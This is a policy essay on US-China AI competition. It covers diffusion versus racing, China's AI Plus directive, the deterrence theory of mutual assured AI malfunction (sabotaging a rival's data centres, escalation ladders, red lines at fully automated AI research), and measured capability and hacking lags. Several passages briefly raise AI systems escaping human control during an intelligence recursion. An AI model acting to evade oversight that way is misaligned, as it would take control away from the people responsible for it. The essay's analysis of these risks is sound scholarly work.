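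Even if Ding is right, states could still compete, because a government that cares about relative gains will want its own economy to adopt AI faster than its rival's. But a contest over adoption lasts for decades and has no clear end, so a country has less reason to skip precautions to get ahead by a few months. Ding thinks it also calls for different policies. He criticises American leaders for concentrating on stopping inventions from leaking to China, and says that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's own supply of AI engineers.

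Diffusion is harder to sell politically. Its benefits go to many firms that each gain a little, as Ding notes, while a policy of dominating one industry benefits a small group that has more reason to lobby for a race.

### What China wants

The best official evidence of China's approach is the AI Plus directive, which the State Council (2025) released in August 2025. It encourages the use of AI in virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. It covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, government and international cooperation. China wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Later plans apply the programme to particular sectors. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation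 Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, an American research centre), includes a commitment to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

The targets are less informative than they look, because a factory that redesigns its production around AI and a worker who has an AI assistant on a phone might both count towards 90%. Only the factory is doing what Ding has in mind. Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable, asks more generally who decides what counts as successful uptake, since technical systems often look more complete to a government than they are.

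China may be running a different race from the one many Americans describe. Its AI Plus directive sets targets for AI use but none for reaching AGI. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which application matters as much as model capability, and see open-source models as a way to gain influence abroad. AI Plus also stresses open source. A government that expected the first AGI to bring a decisive military advantage would have good reason to stop its developers from publishing their models' weights.

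The other reading is that China wants both AGI and immediate applications. According to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, the AI Plus directive stops short of pursuing AGI, but its emphasis on foundational capabilities points to ambitions well beyond immediate applications. The directive calls for research into various paths to better AI and for more data, compute and skilled people, which an AGI project would also need. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, treats AI Plus as a continuation of China's 2017 plan to become a global leader in AI.

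The directive does not mention AGI, but this is weak evidence either way. The State Council issued it to tell provincial governments and ministries to adopt AI, so it would be a strange place to announce a strategic weapons project. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes applications attractive whatever its leaders ultimately want, so their priorities could change as the shortage eases. The first reading fits the public evidence better, but an order to stop publishing model weights, or a state project that pooled the country's compute for one developer, would be a reason to abandon it.

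### Whether talk of a race can cause one

If China is mainly pursuing applications, American talk of a race to superintelligence could do harm. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned more generally that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to see other countries as threats, makes it harder to discuss shared risks, and may start a real one.

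The stag hunt shows how this could happen. In the version where each country holds back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, China would hold back if it put the chance of American restraint at 60%. If speeches about winning lowered that estimate to 40%, China would race, even though neither country's interests had changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference unless they also increased enmity. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles are some evidence that talk can matter.

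The Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review has published a similar argument. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest column by Edemilson Paraná, says that "race narratives can also become performative", meaning that both sides speed up if each assumes that restraint will only let the other move ahead. Paraná describes a security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then seem to justify more restrictions. He adds that American companies invoke China when they argue for data centres and light regulation, and quotes OpenAI's claim that AI is a race the United States "can and must win".

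The argument is sound, but its appearance in the Chinese press is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because China would benefit if the United States relaxed its restrictions. Paraná thinks AI has become too important for the competition between the two countries to soften, and wants their governments to manage it by talking about accidents, misuse and where humans must stay in control.

### Riding out the transition

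Two RAND papers from 2026 consider what the United States should do if it can't be sure that coming first will bring a lasting advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the race or slow AI down.

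The idea comes from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made striking first less attractive. If China couldn't cripple American AI with a surprise attack, it would have less reason to try. The United States would have less to fear from falling briefly behind if it could answer new Chinese weapons quickly.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique from the anonymous blog No News Is Not Good News, lists five assumptions behind a strategy of sprinting to AGI. The strategy assumes that the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack beforehand, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption is 80% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 33%.

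The blog also doubts that the strategy would reassure China, whose leaders might see hardened and dispersed data centres as preparation for a confrontation. Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence seems serious here, because a protected data centre can also train a more powerful model. A weaker objection is that Frelinger and Mueller doubt anyone could detect the arrival of AGI, yet rely on intelligence agencies to spot dangerous uses of AI. But it is easier to notice a new kind of drone or cyberattack than to decide whether a rival's model counts as AGI.

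### Winning by endurance

Jackson (2026) borrows the idea of five races from other analysts in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Countries compete to develop AGI, adopt AI in the economy, use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and dominate the global market for it, while also trying to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. He also borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to some advanced AI and a marathon of adoption afterwards. Jackson himself asks who will benefit most over the marathon, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

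He expects these costs to be a normal part of life with AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

In Jackson's main example, the runner-up in the sprint gets advanced AI later but keeps its costs 5% lower than the winner's, and eventually overtakes it. How long this takes depends on how large the costs are. Suppose that AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year and that the runner-up starts two years late:

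| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years until the runner-up's total is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 362 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | about 6 |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |

Endurance can therefore decide the contest, but only if accidents and disruption consume most of what AI produces. This result also assumes that the winner gains nothing lasting from its head start. If better technology raised the winner's yearly benefit from 100 to 105, then after losses of 90 it would gain 15 a year while the runner-up gained 14.5, and the runner-up would never catch up.

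Many of the measures Jackson recommends cost much less than building a frontier model. Companies can limit how fast an AI agent acts and which systems it can access. Power and telephone companies can keep the ability to run their networks manually, and data centre operators can develop ways to isolate one misbehaving system without shutting down the rest. But a company gains little from protecting itself if failures keep arriving from careless firms connected to it. Because of this externality, governments may have to require everyone to take part.

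American, Chinese and European strategies all mention managing risk, but Jackson finds that none treats it as a source of national advantage. AI Plus, for example, calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response without presenting them as a way to get ahead. If he is right, a state has a selfish reason to adopt some safety measures even if it doesn't trust its rival. His argument applies less well to a disaster that spreads everywhere, since a country could manage its own AI carefully and still suffer from someone else's.

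### If AI automates its own adoption

Ding's theory, and the case for patience that Jackson builds on it, may fail if AI can do the skilled work needed for its own adoption, which earlier technologies such as electricity could not. An AI system that could do an engineer's work might redesign a company's software, teach its staff and run the new system itself. Adoption would then no longer have to wait for a country to train a generation of engineers, and a lag of decades might shrink to a few years. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might become the main driver of its own diffusion. Ding does not address the question in his reply.

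AI may also speed up AI research, so that the leader's advantage grows while its rivals are still adopting older models. No News Is Not Good News objects that, in that case, surviving the transition might only postpone a country's strategic irrelevance. The nuclear comparison would also fail, because a submarine that can survive an attack today will probably still be a deterrent next year, while a defence against this year's AI might be useless against its successor.

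The evidence from current AI is inconclusive. According to the Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI were using agents at least moderately. That is fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but far from automatic. Even much better AI would face some obstacles, since a hospital can't change its procedures as quickly as a program can rewrite code, and a factory needs machines as well as advice. These obstacles matter less for cyberattacks, so a country could gain a military advantage before its economy had changed much.

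Automated adoption would not by itself favour the country that builds the best models. If developers published those models or sold them everywhere, a country with few engineers could adopt AI almost as easily as the United States, and America's advantage in skills would shrink.

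## The case for deterring a rival's bid for dominance

If AI did begin to speed up its own development, one country might pull far ahead, but its rivals could try to stop it before that happened. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

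### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The argument shares Aschenbrenner's premise that a state with sole access to superintelligence could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, but they could damage its AI projects before it gained that power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI depends on data centres too large and hot to bury easily, on companies with lax security and on a fragile supply of chips. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect sabotage before it succeeds.

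Rivals also have a safety motive for deterring a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such a bid to involve an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with almost no human oversight. Humans could lose control of these systems, so even the bidding state's allies would have reason to worry.

A state can respond to a rival's bid for dominance with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The milder responses show that the state is serious and give its rival a chance to stop.

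For deterrence to be stable, states would have to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would also have to keep their data centres somewhat vulnerable and preferably far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks because of a false alarm. States would hold back because they feared sabotage, so they would need little trust in each other, unlike in a stag hunt. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last some years, until states could replace it with something they could verify better.

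Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the incentives of the great powers, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. If so, it is odd that states have done so little to act on those incentives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) asked why, export controls aside, nobody was yet using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. One possible answer is that no country has had a large enough lead to frighten the others. In that case, MAIM is a forecast of what states will do later.

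### Why a declining state might attack

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) rests on an older theory, set out by James Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006, of how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. The rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year, and each now expects to get 50. A war would settle the division for good but leave each side 10 a year worse off. Next year power will shift, and the declining state's expected share will fall to 20. It can therefore expect 40 a year if it fights now, or 20 a year if it waits.

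The rising state could offer a concession, but even the whole 100 this year might not be enough:

| Years after the shift that the declining state cares about | Total from war now | Total from getting 100 this year and 20 a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80 | 120 |
| **3** | 160 | 160 |
| **10** | 440 | 300 |

If the declining state looks more than three years beyond the shift, no present concession can satisfy it.

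Both states would gain from a lasting deal. If the rising state gave its rival 45 a year forever, it would keep 55, while a war now would leave each with 40. But after the shift in power, the rising state could get 70 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 30. The declining state knows this, and it can get 40 by fighting now.

This problem arises when the shift in power is larger than what the two states would together lose by fighting. Here the shift is 30 and the combined loss is 20. If the declining state's share fell only to 35, the rising state would later concede up to 45, and a peaceful deal would be possible. A rising state can therefore reassure its rival by limiting the shift. For AI, this means slowing development, which the threat of sabotage is meant to achieve.

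Promises about superintelligence have the same weakness. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it once it no longer had to fear international pressure. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference would depend on such a promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could instead build the promise into its AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create AI without the same rule. But China would have to be sure that the rule existed and would work, and the United States might not want to constrain itself this way.

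Both sides also lose less from sabotage than from war, so smaller shifts make preventive action tempting. If each side lost 2 a year from an attack instead of 10, a shift of more than 4 would be enough. But this assumes that the attack works and does not escalate.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and object that critics apply the wrong standard when they ask whether retaliation would be reliable. Their objection is fair, but the comparison is flawed because Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

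#### Visibility

A government can usually detect incoming nuclear missiles, but a rival's AI project is harder to assess than to find. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that developers might spread training across many sites or move it underground, and that a rival might misjudge a model's capabilities even if it knew where the model was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on observing a rival's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

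Spies can fill part of the gap while security at AI companies is poor. But Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to stay ahead favor tighter security, which would make it harder for China to tell whether it had reason to attack. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM might stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. That would be a large concession for the leading country, because a rival that can watch a project closely can probably copy it too.

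#### The red line

AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single, unmistakable event. The leading country can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. AI models already help to build their successors, and it isn't obvious at what point between that and full automation a rival should act.

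Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly where the threshold lies, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a recursion might go unnoticed by a rival, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

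MIRI also finds the reasoning circular, because states need inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of compute in data centres, which spies and satellites could watch for more easily. But a state would then have to threaten facilities that also serve ordinary purposes, and everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

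#### Speed

In nuclear deterrence, a state can retaliate after its rival attacks, but under MAIM it has to act before the rival finishes. MIRI fears that a recursion could be over before anyone identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Delaney notes that MAIM needs progress to be moderately fast. If it is too fast, China won't have time to react, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a lead that would justify an attack.

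In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states don't know how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in secret would give states less time to correct their mistakes.

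#### Rebuilding

A threat to destroy cities is terrible even if people could rebuild them quickly, but sabotaging an AI project may only delay it. Developers can return to a saved version of a model, move training elsewhere or build new data centres. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, but this only slowed their progress.

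Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A delay that long might satisfy a country that is behind, since a six-month setback to the leader would erase a six-month lead. But if the leader retaliates and sets its rival back six months too, it regains its lead.

#### Escalation

Nuclear weapons can also deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Suppose China valued successful sabotage at 30 and avoiding a nuclear war at 1,000. If the sabotage were certain to work, a 3% chance that it led to nuclear war would cancel the expected gain. If the sabotage had only an even chance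 of working, a 1.5% chance of war would cancel it.

The ladder is meant to reduce this danger by letting a state begin with small attacks. But small attacks do the least damage, and secret ones make poor warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say both that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage and that states can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that mistakes sabotage for an equipment failure loses time but doesn't know it has been warned.

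### Whether the threat would hold a state back

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose an attempt at superintelligence costs 10 and success is worth 100. Even if sabotage stops four attempts out of five, an attempt is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average. Sabotage deters the state only if it works more than 90% of the time. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include punishment beyond the project itself, which would make escalation more likely.

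Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it only steered states away from the most dangerous methods. This answers the objection better than they make clear, because a state that is free to continue ordinary AI development has something to lose. If ordinary development is worth 30, and sabotage would destroy that too, attempting a recursion is worth 0.2 × 130 − 10 = 16, less than the 30 the state gets by holding back. This is true even though sabotage is no more reliable than before. For the threat to work, the rival must still be able to tell a recursion from ordinary development.

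They also argue that a state would reveal hostile intentions if it hardened its projects against attack despite warnings. But a state might do the same merely to protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience because it would make an attack less tempting, and Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher version in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation. They say this would preserve the chance of an American victory and is not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. According to the theory of shifting power, the danger would be greatest while the defences were being built, because China would know that it would soon be too late to attack.

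Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will happen at about 25%, the product of three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect the United States to disempower it by building superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. These are one person's judgements, and he acknowledges that each government's choice depends on what it expects of the other. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that Chinese attacks cause this delay and the United States does not back down. For anyone relying on MAIM to keep the peace, that risk is at least as important as the 25% estimate.

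### If nuclear deterrence survives

This case assumes that losing the race would be a disaster for the loser. Fearon doubts this in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation, because a disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Even with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

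North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon expects the same to be true of a nuclear power that falls behind in AI. In the earlier example, the declining state's share would then fall to perhaps 45 instead of 20, so waiting would be better than a war that left it with 40.

Fearon argues persuasively that a lead in AI would not soon allow one great power to conquer another. His argument does less to remove the other motive for sabotage, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. He says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own, and a secure nuclear arsenal would not protect China from an American system that escaped control. He also accepts that better AI could weaken existing nuclear forces enough to start a dangerous arms race, even if states later restored the balance.

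Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right, because they would act on their own beliefs. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, compares Japan in 1941, which went to war out of strategic desperation, with a China that expected to lose decisively. But he thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want American companies to keep running so that it could spy on them.

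Mueller describes three ways a country leading the AI race could try to prevent an attack: protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive to its rival. Threatening only the rival's AI projects may not deter it, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy better ones. The approaches also conflict, since a country can't make its data centres as safe as possible while also leaving them vulnerable, as MAIM requires, to reassure its rival. Some measures avoid this conflict, such as getting better at identifying who carried out an attack.

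Mueller recommends that a country in the lead avoid exaggerating what AGI would do for its military power. This would take fewer resources than Mueller's other recommendations, but American officials would find it hard to arrange because companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate the military benefits.

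## How large a leader's advantage is and how long it lasts

People can easily exaggerate the value of a lead in AI, partly because "lead" covers three different things: how many months the follower is behind, what the leader can do in that time, and whether the gap is growing. A long lead may be less useful than a short one that decides a war. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be. None seemed to have a clear answer, although several wanted a larger lead.

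### How many months

Epoch AI measures the gap in general capability between American and Chinese models with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The gap on a given day is the time since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model is that day. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and had not fallen below four months by the end of 2025. Almost all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't, so Epoch AI's separate comparison of open and closed models measures much the same gap.

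Hacking ability bears more directly on military power. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it with short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, and because a model that gets stuck may have the hacking skill but be unable to plan a long attack.

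Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests.

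| Capability | Who trails whom | When | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | China behind the US | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
| General | Open behind closed | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Open behind closed | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Open behind closed | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Open behind closed | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
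| Hacking | GLM-5.3 behind the US | September 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI, via The Straits Times |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 behind closed | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The testers used different methods, so the rows don't form a trend. AISI's two figures are the best evidence that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models may have widened. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which set Chinese models back slightly. The article also forecasts that the lag might be nine months if chip rules tighten and protection against copying improves.

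*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at only about 3% in October. Percentages on such scales mean little. At the end of 2025, the best American model scored 154 on Epoch's index and the best Chinese model scored 145, a difference of about 6%, but no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old.

### What the scores miss

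Counting months backwards can understate a lead just after the leader makes a large jump. Suppose a Chinese model equals the best American model until Monday, and on Tuesday an American company releases a far better one. On Wednesday Epoch's method gives a lag of a day or two, even if China needs a year to match the new model. Something similar happened in hacking, where Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Jumps may also explain why open models in early 2026 were only four months behind but eight points behind on the general index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is normally about seven months of progress.

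Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models for internal use for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for this.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of this difference may arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in those companies' set-ups can lower the scores.

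A model's strength in one field is a poor guide to its strength in another. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But British and American government testers then tried Kimi K3 on real flaws in the Chrome browser and found it far behind in hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Kimi K3 was therefore weak evidence against Amodei's estimate. GLM-5.3 was stronger evidence, because in Anthropic's own tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

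### What a few months are worth

A lag in capability that looks trivial on short tasks can decide whether a long attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's, and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the attack in 19% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it in 72%.

The computing power available to run a model matters as well. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Since task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, the increase was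 equivalent to about ten months of progress. Open models were 5.7 months behind, so a follower with plenty of chips could sometimes outperform a leader that was short of them, although at present the leader also has more chips.

Armed forces then have to put the models to use, and they may do this at different speeds, which benchmarks can't measure. If the leader is six months ahead and both countries need a year to turn a new model into a working weapon, the leader gets the weapon six months before the follower. But if the follower needs only four months, it gets the weapon two months before the leader.

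The best recent example of how a short lead can be used comes from cyber defense. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start that ended when models such as GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the number of flaws is still impressive for a few months' work. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

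In much commercial work, a lag of a few months makes little difference. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked completely, but the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. The San Francisco company Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by giving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder says he would use Anthropic's model if cost weren't a problem, so better models still have value to customers.

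### How followers catch up

Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with far less compute. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank believes that distillation cuts this lead by half. That would leave a gap of six or seven months, close to Epoch's average, but only if the other ways of catching up had no effect. ChinaTalk allows for some of those, and for the months that American companies keep models to themselves, and guesses that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

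One way to catch up is to repeat what someone else has shown to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives these examples but argues that imitation is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that knew at once how a new model worked might need three months to train its own, and by then the leader would have made further progress. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their research and weights.

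Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, probably helps more. A 32-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, but a 1.5-billion-weight model trained the same way scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence like this that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

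American companies now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But a coding model still has to show customers its code and many of its actions, and a rival can run that code and train on what works.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move from follower to leader as well as from leader to follower. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, so hiring may help the leader more than the follower. A follower that stole the leader's model weights would close the gap at once, although the leader could reopen it with its next model.

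As the compute needed for a given AI capability falls, everyone who is behind can reach that capability more easily. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance that frontier models had reached no more than a year earlier. A country can therefore stay ahead for years without keeping any particular capability to itself for long. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lead to keep dangerous capabilities scarce.

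Copying brings a follower closer to the leader but not past it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as warning that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. This dependence on the leader also means that Chinese progress might slow if American progress did. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore think the number of months China is behind is the wrong measure of whether the United States can safely slow down. They ask instead how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States.

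### When a lead grows

A leader can stay six months ahead while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the leader's AI can do tasks that take a person 8 hours, the follower's can do tasks that take 4 hours, and both figures double every six months. After a year, the figures are 32 hours and 16 hours. The leader's AI can still do tasks twice as long as the follower's, but the difference has grown from 4 hours to 16.

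Progress has to speed up for the ratio to grow as well. In the next table, AI starts to help with the leader's research, and the leader's task length doubles every three months. One follower speeds up in the same way six months later, and the other continues at the old pace.

| Months from the start | Leader | Follower that speeds up later | Follower that keeps the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
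| **6** | 32 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| **12** | 128 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| **24** | 2,048 hours | 512 hours | 64 hours |

The follower that speeds up stays six months behind, even as the leader's advantage grows from twofold to fourfold. The follower that keeps the old pace is nine months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two, when the leader's advantage is 32-fold. The two followers look the same for the first six months, so a steady lag is only weak evidence that the leader isn't pulling away.

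AI progress has already sped up once without giving the United States a runaway lead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that frontier AI capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A seven-month lag therefore represents almost twice the capability gap it did in 2023, but Chinese developers sped up too, and their lag did not lengthen.

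AI that does AI research could widen the leader's advantage if the leader had more of it or kept it private. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which measure Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude instantly did work that used to take 26% of the time, the rest would still take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In a year, that would add about four months of progress at the old pace. A rival would fall behind by that much only if its own research didn't speed up, and Chinese developers also have models that write code.

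In the same month, Cunningham and others judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Weaker feedback can still be useful. Suppose people improve an AI model by 10%, and the faster research that results improves it by another 5%, then by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements add up to about 20%, after which further progress depends on people again. If each round produced at least as much improvement as the last, the process would continue without them.

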